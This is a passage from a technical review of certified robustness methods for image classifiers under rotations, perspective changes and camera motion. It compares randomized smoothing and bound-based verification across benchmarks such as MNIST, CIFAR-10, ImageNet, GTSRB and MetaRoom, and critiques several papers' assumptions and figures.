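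Other researchers have avoided loose bounds by searching the parameter range for the worst transformation, treating the network as part of the function being searched. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023) introduces GeoRobust, which runs such a search on large networks without using their internal structure. Its guarantee concerns finding the worst combination of transformations. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) run a single curve through the whole parameter space, which turns a search over several parameters into a search over one. Their method needs a constant that limits how fast the network's output can change along the curve, and it estimates this constant during the search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the estimate is too low, the search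 can miss a failure and wrongly report the network as robust. Cohen and colleagues class the method as unsound.

### Half a pixel and back

Fischer and colleagues' smoothing method, which takes a vote over randomly rotated copies of an image, can handle much larger networks. If the random angles have a standard deviation of 30° and nine in ten copies get the right label, the formula gives a radius of 30° × 1.28, or about 38°.

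This radius is valid only if transformations add up exactly, and interpolation prevents that even for a simple shift. In a row of black pixels (value 0) with one white pixel (value 1), a shift of half a pixel to the right makes each new pixel the average of two old ones, so the white pixel becomes two grey pixels of 0.5. Shifting back by half a pixel averages again and produces 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. The total shift is zero, but the image is now blurred, and its ℓ2 distance from the original is 0.61. Likewise, two rotations of 15° do not give the same image as one rotation of 30°.

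The blur matters because the theorem compares two votes. The vote for the original image uses copies rotated once, by a random angle β. The vote for an image already rotated by γ uses copies rotated twice, first by γ and then by β. If two rotations were exactly equivalent to a single rotation by γ + β, both votes would draw on the same family of images, with the angles centred on different values. Because of interpolation, the images in the second vote are slightly different from any in the first.

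Fischer and colleagues treat the difference as a small attack on pixel values. They look for an upper bound E on the ℓ2 distance between an image rotated by γ and then by β and the same image rotated once by β + γ. They then use ordinary pixel-noise smoothing to build a classifier whose label cannot change within that distance. The full method takes a vote over rotated copies of the image, where the label of each copy comes from a vote over noisy versions of it. In one setting on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 50 rotated copies with 2,500 noisy versions each required 125,000 classifications and took about 100 seconds per image.

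The certificate is valid only if E correctly bounds the error. For small images, Fischer and colleagues sample β and use interval arithmetic to cover every γ in the allowed range. They also darken the edges of the image and blur it slightly before classification, which reduces the error. For rotations within 30°, they certified 90% of images on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. The interval calculation required too much computation for ImageNet, so they used the largest error over ten random values of γ. The ImageNet figure of 16% within 30° therefore holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random. All these figures are corrected results, because the first published version had a bug in the code.

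Their paper also describes a problem with DeepG and most other methods for rotation. A certificate usually starts from an upright test photograph and covers its rotated copies, but a camera in use may deliver an image already turned by an unknown angle, without the upright original. This doesn't matter for pixel noise, because if the original lies within a certified distance of the received image, both have the same label. But rotating the received image back does not restore the original, so a certificate for the received image may not cover the original.

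To guarantee the label of a received image, Fischer and colleagues need an E that holds for the unknown original. One option is to choose an E that covers about 99% of images like those in the training data and accept the remaining risk. They tested this on 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°, and certified for 91 of them that the label was correct and the same as for the upright original. The other option is to run the interpolation backwards and bound every original that could have produced the received image. In their example, if the received image was rotated by between 23° and 26°, one pixel of the original must have had a value between 0.73 and 1. This method doesn't depend on training data, but it is slower and gives looser bounds.

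### Covering the arc with balls

In TSS, Li and colleagues first separate out the transformations whose parameters add up exactly when the transformation is repeated. These include Gaussian blur, brightness changes, and shifts by whole pixels if a mirror image fills the gap at the border. For these, they apply smoothing directly to the parameter and choose the random distribution to suit the transformation. For blur, for instance, whose strength can only be positive, exponentially distributed noise gives a larger certified radius than Gaussian noise.

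For rotation and scaling, the method returns to adding noise to the pixels instead of voting over angles. It rotates the image to a series of evenly spaced angles and uses smoothing to compute a certified ℓ2 ball around each rotated copy. If the balls leave no gap along the arc of rotated images, the label is the same at every angle. The previous section used the same construction to cover the shifting edge with 21 small balls. It never requires two rotations in a row.

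The difficult part is proving that the balls cover every angle between the sampled ones. Li and colleagues place a second, finer series of angles between each neighbouring pair and compute how far the image at each fine angle is from the nearer of the two ball centres. A Lipschitz constant then limits how much further away the image could be between two fine angles. They derive this constant from the image, and a pixel contributes more to it if it is far from the centre, where rotation moves it faster, and if its path crosses strong contrasts.

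Using two series saves a lot of computation, because only the ball centres need votes from the classifier. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 556 centres with 200 fine angles per interval, or about 111,000 rotated images, and computed the distances in less than two seconds per photograph. The distance calculation covers every angle. The only probabilistic part of the certificate is the vote, which had an error level of 0.1%.

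In 2021, Li and colleagues reported certificates for 30.4% of 500 ImageNet images for rotations within 30°, and for 26.4% when the size changed by up to 30%. They describe these as the first rigorous certificates of this kind on the full ImageNet dataset. On CIFAR-10, they certified 70.6% of images for rotations within 10° and 63.6% within 30°. The smoothed ImageNet model still classified 37.8% of images correctly under their rotation attacks, so its true robustness to rotation lies between 30.4% and 37.8%. An ordinary network of the same design classified 37.0% correctly under the strongest attack, so smoothing provided a proof but made the model barely harder to fool.

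The 30.4% appears to remain the highest certified figure for ImageNet rotations within 30°. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) improves on TSS only for transformations that add up exactly, which excludes rotation. It bounds how fast the smoothed model's output can change with the transformation's parameter, and adapts the bound to the parameter's current value. For shifts of up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically on ImageNet, it reports 49% certified accuracy, against 45% for GSmooth, another smoothing method, and 28% for TSS.

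The last comparison is doubtful because Li and colleagues had themselves reported 50.0% for all shifts of up to 100 pixels in any direction, which includes every shift in the 56-pixel test. A model's certified accuracy cannot fall when the range shrinks, so the two evaluations must have used different models, images or settings. The 49% is therefore weak evidence of progress since TSS.

### A certain proof or a probable one

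The certificate from DeepG, a line-based method, holds with certainty for the original network, which still runs at its normal speed. The certificate from TSS, a smoothing method, has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and covers only the smoothed model, which is much slower. For a car or an aircraft that must react to each camera frame, the delay could matter more than the chance of error.

In return, smoothing can handle networks and images that the line-based methods cannot. In a comparison by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, DeepG was close to TSS for rotations within 10°, certifying 62.5% against 70.6%. Within 30°, DeepG certified only 10.6%, while TSS certified 63.6%. Super-DeepG makes small cells practical to compute and might recover some of this loss, but Cohen and colleagues do not report CIFAR-10 results beyond 10°. On larger photographs, the available figures are 18% within 5° for TinyImageNet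 and 30.4% within 30° for ImageNet, from different networks and sets of classes.

### What depth takes away

All these methods need a formula that gives the reading position from only the pixel's location and the transformation parameter. When a camera shifts, parallax makes that position depend on depth as well. DeepG could still fit lines to the resulting pixel values, but it would need the depth of every pixel, which a single photograph does not provide.

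The methods also assume that the original image contains every colour in the transformed one. Rotating a flat image breaks this assumption in the corners, where parts of the scene outside the original frame would come into view. Li and colleagues therefore black out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the image, in both the original and the rotated copies. This works because the missing region is at the border and known in advance. It would not work for a hidden surface, such as the side of a van, that comes into view in the middle of the picture, because blacking out that area would remove the object itself.

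When a flat image is rotated, interpolation makes pixel values change continuously with the angle, though not always smoothly. DeepG, Super-DeepG and TSS can therefore all use a Lipschitz constant to bound how much those values change between two sampled angles. Occlusion makes this bound too loose to be useful or rules it out.

Even with a perfect model of the scene, certifying a transformation with many parameters can take too much computation. Super-DeepG divides each parameter's range into equal slices and evaluates every combination. With 250 slices per parameter, a rotation needs 250 evaluations per pixel and cell, and a shift in two directions needs 62,500. A camera pose has six parameters, so it would need about 240 trillion.

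For smoothing, the blur from a second interpolation was small enough to treat as pixel noise. But no program can apply a second camera movement to the image produced by the first without knowing the depth of the scene and what lies behind its visible surfaces.

A flat surface such as a road sign avoids most of these difficulties because it has no hidden parts and a homography gives the position from which to read each pixel for any camera pose. Durand and colleagues could therefore extend the method (fitting a line, bounding its error and shifting it) to changes of perspective.

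## What can be guaranteed when the camera moves around a flat surface?

One photograph of a flat surface is enough to compute how that surface looks from another camera pose, provided we know where its plane lies. Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign and then turns and moves. Durand and colleagues start from a standard formula for the 3-by-3 matrix that links the two views:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

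K contains the focal length and the position of the image centre, and converts a viewing direction into a pixel position. K⁻¹ does the reverse. R is the camera's rotation and t is its change in position. The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance from the camera's initial position to the surface's plane.

For points on the plane, the part in brackets converts the first camera's coordinates to the second's. If X is a point in the first camera's coordinates, its coordinates for the second camera are RX + t. Every point on the plane satisfies nᵀX + d = 0, so −nᵀX/d equals 1, and multiplying t by it turns RX + t into (R − t nᵀ/d)X. A pixel determines only the direction of X, but the unknown distance multiplies all three coordinates equally, so it cancels when the camera divides by depth.

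To apply H to a pixel (u₀, v₀), we add a third coordinate equal to 1. The new horizontal position is

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃),

and the vertical position v has the second row of H in the numerator. For flat rotations, shears and other affine transformations, the denominator is 1 everywhere, so equal steps in the old picture along any one line stay equal in the new one. In a general homography the denominator varies across the image, which is why the far edge of a slanted sign looks shorter than the near edge. The textbook chapter *Homographies* shows that straight lines stay straight under such a map, although parallel lines may not stay parallel.

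### A yaw of five degrees

Let the camera yaw by an angle ψ, and take a pixel w to the right of the image centre and b below it in the new view. With focal length F, it takes its colour from the position

w₀ = F · (F sin ψ + w cos ψ) / (F cos ψ − w sin ψ), b₀ = F · b / (F cos ψ − w sin ψ)

in the original. For a focal length of 50 pixels and a turn of 5°, the pixel 10 to the right of the centre reads the original at 14.63, a move of 4.63 pixels. The centre pixel moves by 4.37, so no single shift reproduces the turn. Adding a uniform stretch doesn't help either. The pixel 10 to the left of the centre moves by 4.47, and under a shift plus a stretch the centre would move by the average of the two sides, 4.55.

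The formula is undefined where its denominator is zero, at the critical angle ψ = arctan(F/w). For the pixel 10 to the right, this is 78.7°. That pixel's line of sight already points 11.3° to the right of the camera's axis, so after a turn of 78.7° it points exactly sideways, parallel to the original image plane, and never meets it. Near that angle the reading position grows without bound and no Lipschitz constant exists. In the tests by Durand and colleagues, every pixel's critical angle was between 72° and 90°, far outside the ranges they certified.

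### Turning the camera and moving it

If the camera only turns, t is zero and the formula becomes H = KRK⁻¹. This no longer depends on n or d, so the scene doesn't have to be flat. Photographers rely on this when they stitch a panorama from pictures taken by a camera turning on the spot.

When the camera changes position, the image transformation again depends on the surface's orientation n and distance d. The camera's movement t and the distance affect the image only through the ratio t/d, so moving 10 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres has the same effect as moving 1 metre at 100 metres. A certificate for a change of position therefore depends on a distance and an orientation that the photograph alone doesn't supply.

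Parallax also limits the guarantee. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways camera movement of 10 centimetres shifts a sign 10 metres away by 10 pixels and a hill one kilometre away by a tenth of a pixel. The homography for the sign shifts both by 10 pixels because it treats the hill as part of the sign's plane. The certified set therefore contains images that show the sign correctly but the background incorrectly. Durand and colleagues assume that parallax is negligible and propose the method for mostly flat scenes.

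### Bounding the pixels

The rest of the method follows Batten and colleagues and bounds every pixel's curve with two straight lines on each side. The new factor in the Lipschitz constant is the speed at which the reading position moves. For yaw, the horizontal speed is F(F² + w²)/(F cos ψ − w sin ψ)². For the pixel 10 to the right and turns between 0° and 5°, it peaks at 0.95 pixels per degree, at 5°. The speed multiplied by the largest contrast between neighbouring pixels bounds how fast the brightness can change.

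Durand and colleagues also made the search for each line's largest error more efficient. In a comparison on flat rotations, the time for each CIFAR-10 colour photograph fell from 910 to 99 seconds for a 5° range, but only from 891 to 531 seconds for a 20° range. The bounds were up to 7% tighter.

In April 2026 they published a correction to their code, which had left the slope of the fitted line out of the Lipschitz constant. Without the slope, the constant can be too small, so a bound may not move far enough to be valid. The certified percentages for the benchmark networks are the same in the versions with and without the correction notice, so either the error changed no result or the published figures predate the fix.

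They call their work the first formal verification of projective transformations that needs no simulation, substitute network or explicit camera model. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) had already dealt with a moving camera in aircraft landing, but it did so by rebuilding the pinhole camera as a neural network with hand-set weights. It joined this network to the one that controls the aircraft, so that a verifier could check both together.

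### Results on benchmark networks

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the yearly verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB German traffic signs, which fall into 43 classes. All six numbers in the pose formula can change at once, but each test changed only one. The table gives the share of images certified for the main network on each dataset.

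| Camera movement | Effect on the picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | Flat rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | Perspective change | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | Perspective change | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | Perspective change | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | Shear | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | Vertical stretch | 53% | 24% | 0% |

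Computing the bounds took 42 seconds on average for MNIST and about half an hour for CIFAR-10. For GTSRB the bounds took five minutes, but the verification that followed took an hour and a half, and 178 of the 600 cases timed out.

On MNIST, the certified share fell as the yaw range grew, from 76% for 1° to 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and 0% for 10°. These results are for undivided ranges. Durand and colleagues point out that partitioning the ranges is the usual remedy but do not report results with it.

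The three rows for changes of position are valid for certain distortions of digits and signs, but they don't describe a car driving past a signpost. A sideways movement produces a shear only if the picture lies on the ground beneath a level camera, so that nearby ground, at the bottom of the image, moves further than distant ground. For an upright sign facing the camera, a sideways movement gives a plain shift and a forward movement gives a plain zoom. The top half of a ground picture would also have to show sky, which the formula shears in the opposite direction.

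### Weak networks or loose bounds?

Durand and colleagues conclude that the benchmark networks are systematically vulnerable to projective changes. They suggest that roll and sideways movement gave better results because these are affine, and so closer to pixel noise and to the transformations common in training. But vertical movement is also affine under their assumptions, and it scored only 24% on CIFAR-10.

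The size of the movement is a simpler explanation for the angles. A critical angle of 72° at the edge of a 32-pixel image implies a focal length of about 49 pixels. A yaw of 5° then moves the whole picture by more than 4 pixels, while a roll of 5° leaves the centre in place and moves a point 14 pixels from it by 1.2 pixels. Most of the yaw's effect is an ordinary shift, and the remainder is about half a pixel at the edge. A network that fails under this yaw may simply be sensitive to shifts.

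It is also unclear how many of the uncertified images the networks would get wrong. The verifier, VENUS, is complete only for the set between the lines, so its counterexample may be an image that no camera would take. An easy check would be to compute the true image at the counterexample's camera angle and run the network on it. Durand and colleagues report no such check and no attack, so their figures give only a lower limit on robustness.

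Loose bounds can produce very low scores. Batten and colleagues raised one certified share from 0% to 32% by adding a second line on each side. Durand and colleagues already use two lines, but a pixel's curve over a 4-pixel movement can have more bends than two lines can follow.

Timeouts leave more cases undecided. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, the verifier certified 6% of images for yaw and ran out of time on another 50%. With unlimited time and the same bounds, it could certify anywhere from 6% to 56%.

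Durand and colleagues set the tolerance in their Lipschitz search to 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of 255 grey levels. Their algorithm adds this tolerance to every correction, even for a pixel that never changes, so at each camera angle the set lets pixels vary independently by up to about 2.5 grey levels in either direction. A network that fails under pixel noise of that size can't get a certificate for any camera movement, including one that would never fool it.

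This could explain much of the 0% on traffic signs. The network is one of three sign classifiers that Postovan and Erașcu built for *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023). The classifiers' weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, to suit devices with little computing power. Durand and colleagues tested the least accurate of the three, which labels 81.5% of the German signs correctly, so about 18 of 100 typical images would fail before the camera moves.

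The competition tests these classifiers on nine images, three for each network, with pixel noise of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels, which makes 45 cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that no tool proved any case robust and that the best tool found counterexamples for 36, leaving nine undecided. An image with no counterexample found at either 1 or 3 levels accounts for two of those nine cases, so there can be at most four such images. Noise of three grey levels or less can therefore change the label of at least five of the nine images.

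These counterexamples are real failures under pixel noise, and they support the view of Durand and colleagues that the traffic-sign networks are brittle. The 0% for camera movement may largely repeat this finding about pixel noise. It doesn't show that a yaw of any size, including 5°, makes the network misread a sign.

### What fills the edge of the picture

When the camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the original photograph. With a focal length of 50 pixels and a yaw of 5°, almost five of 32 columns have no matching pixels in the photograph. A certifier has to fill them by some rule, called padding, and the benchmark tests filled them with black.

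Durand and colleagues compared five rules for filling the gap at the image's edge on CIFAR-10. For yaw up to 2.5°, they certified 34% of images with black padding, 33% with grey padding and 35% with wrapping, which fills the gap from the opposite edge. They certified 42% when they repeated the edge pixels or mirrored the image. For yaw up to 5°, they certified between 7% and 9% with all five rules. The black strip therefore accounts for some of the failures at small angles but few at larger ones. On GTSRB, mirroring made no difference.

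A real camera would show more of the scene in those columns, which none of the five rules reproduces. Each certificate therefore covers images with made-up borders, and the true view can fall outside the certified set even when the surface is perfectly flat and the camera only turns.

For traffic signs, much of this problem is avoidable. Postovan and Erașcu describe sign recognition as two tasks, finding the sign in the camera's frame and then classifying the cut-out part. The rest of the frame could supply the missing columns. A detector that keeps the sign centred would also undo most of the 4-pixel shift, leaving a much milder change for the classifier. The certificate would then have to cover the detector's errors too.

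### A runway in 32 by 32 pixels

Durand and colleagues also tried the method on a task from their own industry: detecting whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. They chose this low-risk use in line with aviation guidance. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels to keep verification feasible. They trained the network on rotated, shifted and tilted copies of the images, but not specifically for robustness. It classified 594 of 656 test images correctly, or 91%.

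They then certified only 16% of images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1°. The test used only images the network had classified correctly, so mistakes made before the movement don't explain the low figures.

By a rough calculation, moving the camera 10 centimetres barely changes such an image. If the camera is 100 metres above the ground and has a 60° field of view (a focal length of 28 pixels), moving it 10 centimetres sideways shifts the bottom row of the image by 0.016 of a pixel, and rows nearer the horizon by less. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel's brightness then changes by less than 0.01 unless neighbouring pixels differ by more than about 0.6. If the runway test used the same tolerance as the benchmark tests, the slack in the bounds was larger than the effect of the movement for nearly every pixel, and the 16% mainly measures resistance to faint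 pixel noise.

A 1° turn moves the same picture by about half a pixel, far more than the tolerance. But that test also includes the slack, so only the further fall from 16% to 1% would be evidence about turning.

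## Can random sampling of camera positions give a guarantee for scenes with depth?

For a scene with depth, certification requires a 3D model that can render the view from any camera pose. Occlusion still makes pixel values jump as the camera moves, but randomized smoothing doesn't need to bound those jumps, because its theorem depends only on how often a classifier gives each label over random poses. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to cameras moving in a simulated room.

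### Voting over moved cameras

The method stores the scene as a dense, coloured point cloud. If the camera turns by a rotation R and shifts by t, a point P has the coordinates R⁻¹(P − t) relative to the moved camera, and the pinhole formula gives its pixel. When several points land in the same pixel, the pixel takes the colour of the point nearest the camera, which reproduces occlusion.

The smoothed classifier moves the camera at random many times, renders each view from the point cloud, runs an ordinary network on all the views and returns the most common label. For motion along one axis, the usual smoothing formula gives the certified radius in metres or degrees. If the random movements have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, certifying a radius of 0.1 m requires the network to give the right label on at least 84% of the random views.

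Hu and colleagues estimated this share from 1,000 views per image, with 99% confidence. Certifying 0.1 m requires the right label on roughly 870 of the 1,000 views. Even if all 1,000 get the right label, the method can't certify more than 2.6 standard deviations, or 0.26 m.

The method computes every view directly from the points, so two successive camera movements give exactly the same picture as the single combined movement. It therefore needs no correction for repeated interpolation, unlike Fischer and colleagues' smoothing for rotations of flat images.

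### Which movements add up

The radius formula also requires that the parameters of two successive movements add together. This holds for shifts in any direction and for turns about one fixed axis, but not for turns about different axes. For example, a camera that pitches up by 90° and then yaws left by 90° faces left, but if it yaws first and then pitches, it faces the ceiling.

A turn can also change the direction of a later shift. If a camera turns by R₁ and shifts by t₁, then turns by R₂ and shifts by t₂, its total rotation is R₁R₂ and its total shift is t₁ + R₁t₂. For example, a camera that turns 90° to the left and then moves one metre forward ends up one metre to the left of where it began.

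The main theorem of Hu and colleagues nevertheless adds the parameters for any combination of three shifts and a rotation about a fixed axis. This is harmless if the random shifts are equally strong in all directions, because rotation then leaves their distribution unchanged. If their strength varies by direction, as the theorem allows, the stated radius doesn't follow in general. The published results are unaffected, because each experiment moves the camera along or around a single axis. For rotations about a changing axis, the paper gives the rule for combining movements but no radius.

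### Twenty objects on a table

For their tests, Hu and colleagues built MetaRoom, a dataset of 20 household objects, such as an apple, a laptop and a rubber duck. Each object stands on a small table in the middle of a simulated room, which the dataset stores as a point cloud with a spacing of 2.5 mm. The 120 test images, each 160 by 90 pixels, show every object from six sides at a distance of 2.8 m. The training images show the same objects, but from angles at least 15° away from the test angles.

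The table gives results for smoothed versions of ResNet-50. The fourth column counts an image only if the model labelled it correctly at all 100 camera positions tested within the range.

| Camera movement | Range | Correct without movement | Correct at all 100 tested positions | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or back | 10 cm each way | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | 5 cm each way | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
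| Vertical | 5 cm each way | 94.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll | 7° each way | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | 2.5° each way | 94.2% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | 2.5° each way | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

The certificates are close to the best that these models could achieve. For forward and backward movement, 98 of the 120 images (81.7%) were certified, and the model withstood all the tested positions on only one more. The largest gap between the two counts is 11 images, for sideways movement.

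The movements are also large enough to matter. By the pinhole formula, a sideways shift of 5 cm moves the object by about 7 pixels and a wall 3 m behind it by about 3, so the certified range includes real parallax. A yaw of 2.5° moves the whole picture by 17 pixels. Durand and colleagues certified far fewer images for yaws that moved a smaller picture by about 4 pixels. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because Durand and colleagues sought proofs that hold with certainty for ordinary networks, while the MetaRoom test uses one example of each object and a vote over many views.

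### Where do the extra views come from?

To run the smoothed model, a robot needs many views from around the camera's actual pose for every frame. A program can render these views only if it has a 3D model of the scene and the camera's actual pose, but the certificate is useful because that pose is uncertain. If the program renders views around the planned pose instead, the vote no longer depends on the camera's image. And with a complete model of the scene, a person could label its objects in advance.

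A robot can avoid rendering by physically moving its camera. Hu and colleagues tested smoothing on a robot arm with a camera in its hand, using six flat shapes and 114 test poses. The smoothed model took a vote over ten randomly moved views. Without smoothing, the network classified 83.3% of images correctly when the camera stayed still. They then tested ten camera positions, each within 1.25 cm along one axis or 2.5° about it, and counted an image as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at all ten. The unsmoothed network's accuracy on this test was between 74.6% and 82.5%, depending on the axis. Smoothing raised these accuracies by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, or four images at most.

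The arm test produced no certificates. Ten views would have been too few for useful ones, because even if all ten gave the same prediction, they would certify only about 2 mm at 99% confidence with the noise used for shifts.

### Moving the noise into the pixels

*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for extra views at run time. The smoothed model adds random noise to the pixels of the frame it receives, so it needs neither a scene model nor a pose. Only certification requires rendered views, which can be prepared in advance.

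The certifier covers the range of camera motion with certified ℓ2 balls, as TSS does for 2D image rotations. The balls are centred on views rendered at evenly spaced poses. TSS uses a Lipschitz constant to show that the balls leave no gaps, but occlusion rules out that argument for scenes with depth.

The replacement relies on how pixels change in pictures drawn from point clouds. As the camera moves, a pixel keeps one point's colour for some distance, then switches abruptly to another's. If the step between two poses is shorter than every such stretch, each pixel can switch at most once during the step, so its colour at any pose in between matches its colour at one end or the other.

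Let D be the ℓ2 distance between the views at the two ends of a step. Each pixel of an intermediate view matches one end, so the view's squared distances from the two ends add up to D². The nearer end is therefore at most D/√2 away, and balls of any larger radius around the two ends cover the whole step. For example, if 100 pixel values differ by 0.1 between the two views, D is 1 and the radius has to exceed 0.71. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the model must then give the right label on at least 92% of the noisy copies. A pixel that jumps from bright wall to dark post increases D, but the argument still holds.

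Hu and colleagues summarise their result as about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected frames. Both figures are relative to camera motion smoothing. For forward and backward movement within 1 cm, camera motion smoothing certified 49.1% of the MetaRoom images and pixel smoothing certified 39.2%, or 80% as many. Pixel smoothing used about 3,500 rendered frames per image instead of 10,000, and took 173 seconds instead of 2,086. For movement within 2 cm, it certified 30.0% of the images, or 63% as many as camera motion smoothing.

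The 39.2% also depends on a diffusion model, an image-generating network that here removes the noise before classification. Without it, pixel smoothing certified 22.3% for movement within 1 cm and 14.2% within 10 cm. Noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range hides much of the picture, while camera motion smoothing adds no noise to the pixels. The comparison understates the harm from this noise, because both methods used networks prepared for pixel noise. That preparation probably explains much of the fall in camera motion smoothing's result from 81.7% within 10 cm in 2022 to 49.1% within 1 cm here.

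The saving in frames depends on the settings. The 2024 comparison used 10,000 views for camera motion smoothing, ten times as many as the 2022 tests. Pixel smoothing needs more frames as the range grows, whereas camera motion smoothing can use the same number of views for any range. Pixel smoothing's 3,500 frames span 2 cm, so at the same spacing a 20 cm span (10 cm each way) would take 35,000.

The experiments also don't fully meet the theorem's condition on step length. A point may be visible in a pixel only briefly before another covers it, and the step must be shorter than the shortest such appearance. Hu and colleagues chose a step short enough for more than 99% of pixels. In the rest, a third colour could appear between two frames, which would violate the theorem's assumptions.

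A related weakness is that the proof measures each point's stretch from its first appearance in the pixel to its last. If a near object hides a point of the wall and then briefly uncovers it, the method can miss the point's return. For a yaw of up to 0.25°, the certified share stayed at 15.0% when the number of frames rose from 5,000 to 7,000. This suggests that the results don't depend on the exact step between frames, but it doesn't fix the proof, so the published percentages are strictly estimates of what the method could certify.

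### Points from a single view

One variant of pixel smoothing needs only the points visible from the starting pose, not a point cloud of the whole scene. Those points could come from a stereo camera, a depth sensor or a network that estimates depth. In MetaRoom, this variant certified 40.0% for movement within 1 cm, using 5,900 frames per image.

The variant assumes that whenever a point not seen in the first view comes into the picture, a point from the first view lies within δ pixels of it and is at least as close to the camera. The method then takes the smallest distance that any known point travels across a pixel, subtracts 2δ and calculates a safe step from what is left. A point can travel at most one pixel before leaving the pixel, so δ must be less than half a pixel. Newly revealed strips can therefore be only about a pixel wide. This allows small movements around a box, but not a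 two-metre move that reveals the whole side of a van.

The certifier can choose the step from the single view, but to complete the certificate it still has to compare the pictures at all 5,900 poses. It can't reconstruct those pictures from the first view's points alone, because the points don't include surfaces hidden from that view. In MetaRoom, the simulator provides the pictures, but a real robot would have to take photographs about 3 micrometres apart.

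### Ten micrometres in the competition

Smoothing certificates hold only with high probability. In the workshop paper *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023), Hu, Liu and Zhao give up random sampling to obtain certificates that hold with certainty. They render the point cloud at densely spaced poses to capture every value each pixel takes, enclose these values between linear bounds, and pass the bounds to a neural network verifier. They report that this takes less computation than smoothing when the range of motion is small.

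A simplified version of this task has been part of the yearly verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues list networks with 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters for the 2025 contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes the same task with colour images of 32 by 56 pixels. The camera moves forward or back by, for example, 10 micrometres, or yaws by 0.00025°.

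α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, won in both years. The main track in 2025 had 16 benchmarks, including MetaRoom, and the best tool on each received 100 points. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600, so no tool did better on MetaRoom. The score is relative to the other tools and doesn't give the share of camera movements that α,β-CROWN proved safe. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 with 1,360 points, and Vibecheck came second in 2026.

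The ranges are 10,000 times smaller than the 10 cm and 2.5° in the smoothing tests. For an object 2.8 m away, a 10-micrometre movement shifts the edge of the small picture by about one ten-thousandth of a pixel. But when a different point becomes the nearest one in a pixel, the pixel's colour changes by the full difference between the two points' colours, however small the movement.

As the range grows, more pixels can switch, and the competition's box of pixel ranges includes every combination of switches, even those that no camera position produces. Smoothing avoids this problem because it runs the network only on views that the renderer can produce.

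Camera motion smoothing can certify a radius of one standard deviation of the noise even if the network mislabels up to 16% of the random views, whereas a deterministic certificate requires the network to label every view in the range correctly.

Partitioning could extend the deterministic method to larger ranges, but a range of 10 cm each way contains 10,000 cells of the competition's size. Even at one second per cell, certifying a single image would take almost three hours.

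### Learned scenes and laser scanners

ViewRS, by Ruan and colleagues, renders views from a radiance field. It adds random noise to the camera's viewpoint parameters and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the resulting views. The smoothed classifier keeps its label as long as the parameters stay within a certified distance of their original values.

Adding noise to a viewpoint's coordinates avoids the problem that successive rotations don't combine by adding their angles, because the method never applies one movement after another. All the coordinates can therefore vary together. But the vote requires the camera's coordinates relative to the object, so rendering views around an unknown pose remains difficult. The certificate also covers only rendered views of one learned object, so each new object needs its own radiance field.

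COMMIT (AAAI 2025) certifies object detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a point cloud. Both inputs change together when an object turns. COMMIT adds noise to the image and to the LiDAR points, with a different strength for each, then divides the range of rotation into small intervals and bounds how much both inputs can change within each interval. The certificate covers whether the smoothed detector still finds the object and how well its predicted box overlaps the true one. This is closer to what driving requires than a certificate for a whole-image label, but the tests took place in a driving simulator.

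### One axis at a time

When a car brakes, its camera pitches, drops and moves forward at once. None of the MetaRoom results covers such a combination. A model could be safe for every pitch within 2.5° and for every vertical shift within 5 cm, yet fail when both happen together. In the 2022 tests, each row of results came from a network trained for the movement in that row, so no single network was certified for all six movements.

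Camera motion smoothing is better suited than partitioning to combined movements because the number of views in its vote doesn't have to grow with the number of parameters. Partitioning six axes into 3,500 steps each would produce about 2 × 10²¹ poses.

However, a combined certificate needs a more consistent network. Suppose the camera makes all three shifts and one turn, each by one standard deviation of the noise. The combined distance is √4 = 2 standard deviations, so the network has to be right on almost 98% of the random views instead of 84%. Those views would also vary more, because the noise would act on all four parameters at once.

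## Can every image rendered from a range of camera positions be bounded?

A renderer is a computer program, so a certifier can carry bounds through it as it does through a neural network. Given a range of camera poses, the certifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every pixel. These bounds form an abstract image, which contains every picture the renderer could draw from that range and usually many that it could not. A neural network verifier takes the abstract image as its input set. Unlike camera motion smoothing, this method gives a certificate that holds with certainty for an ordinary network.

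### Scenes made of triangles

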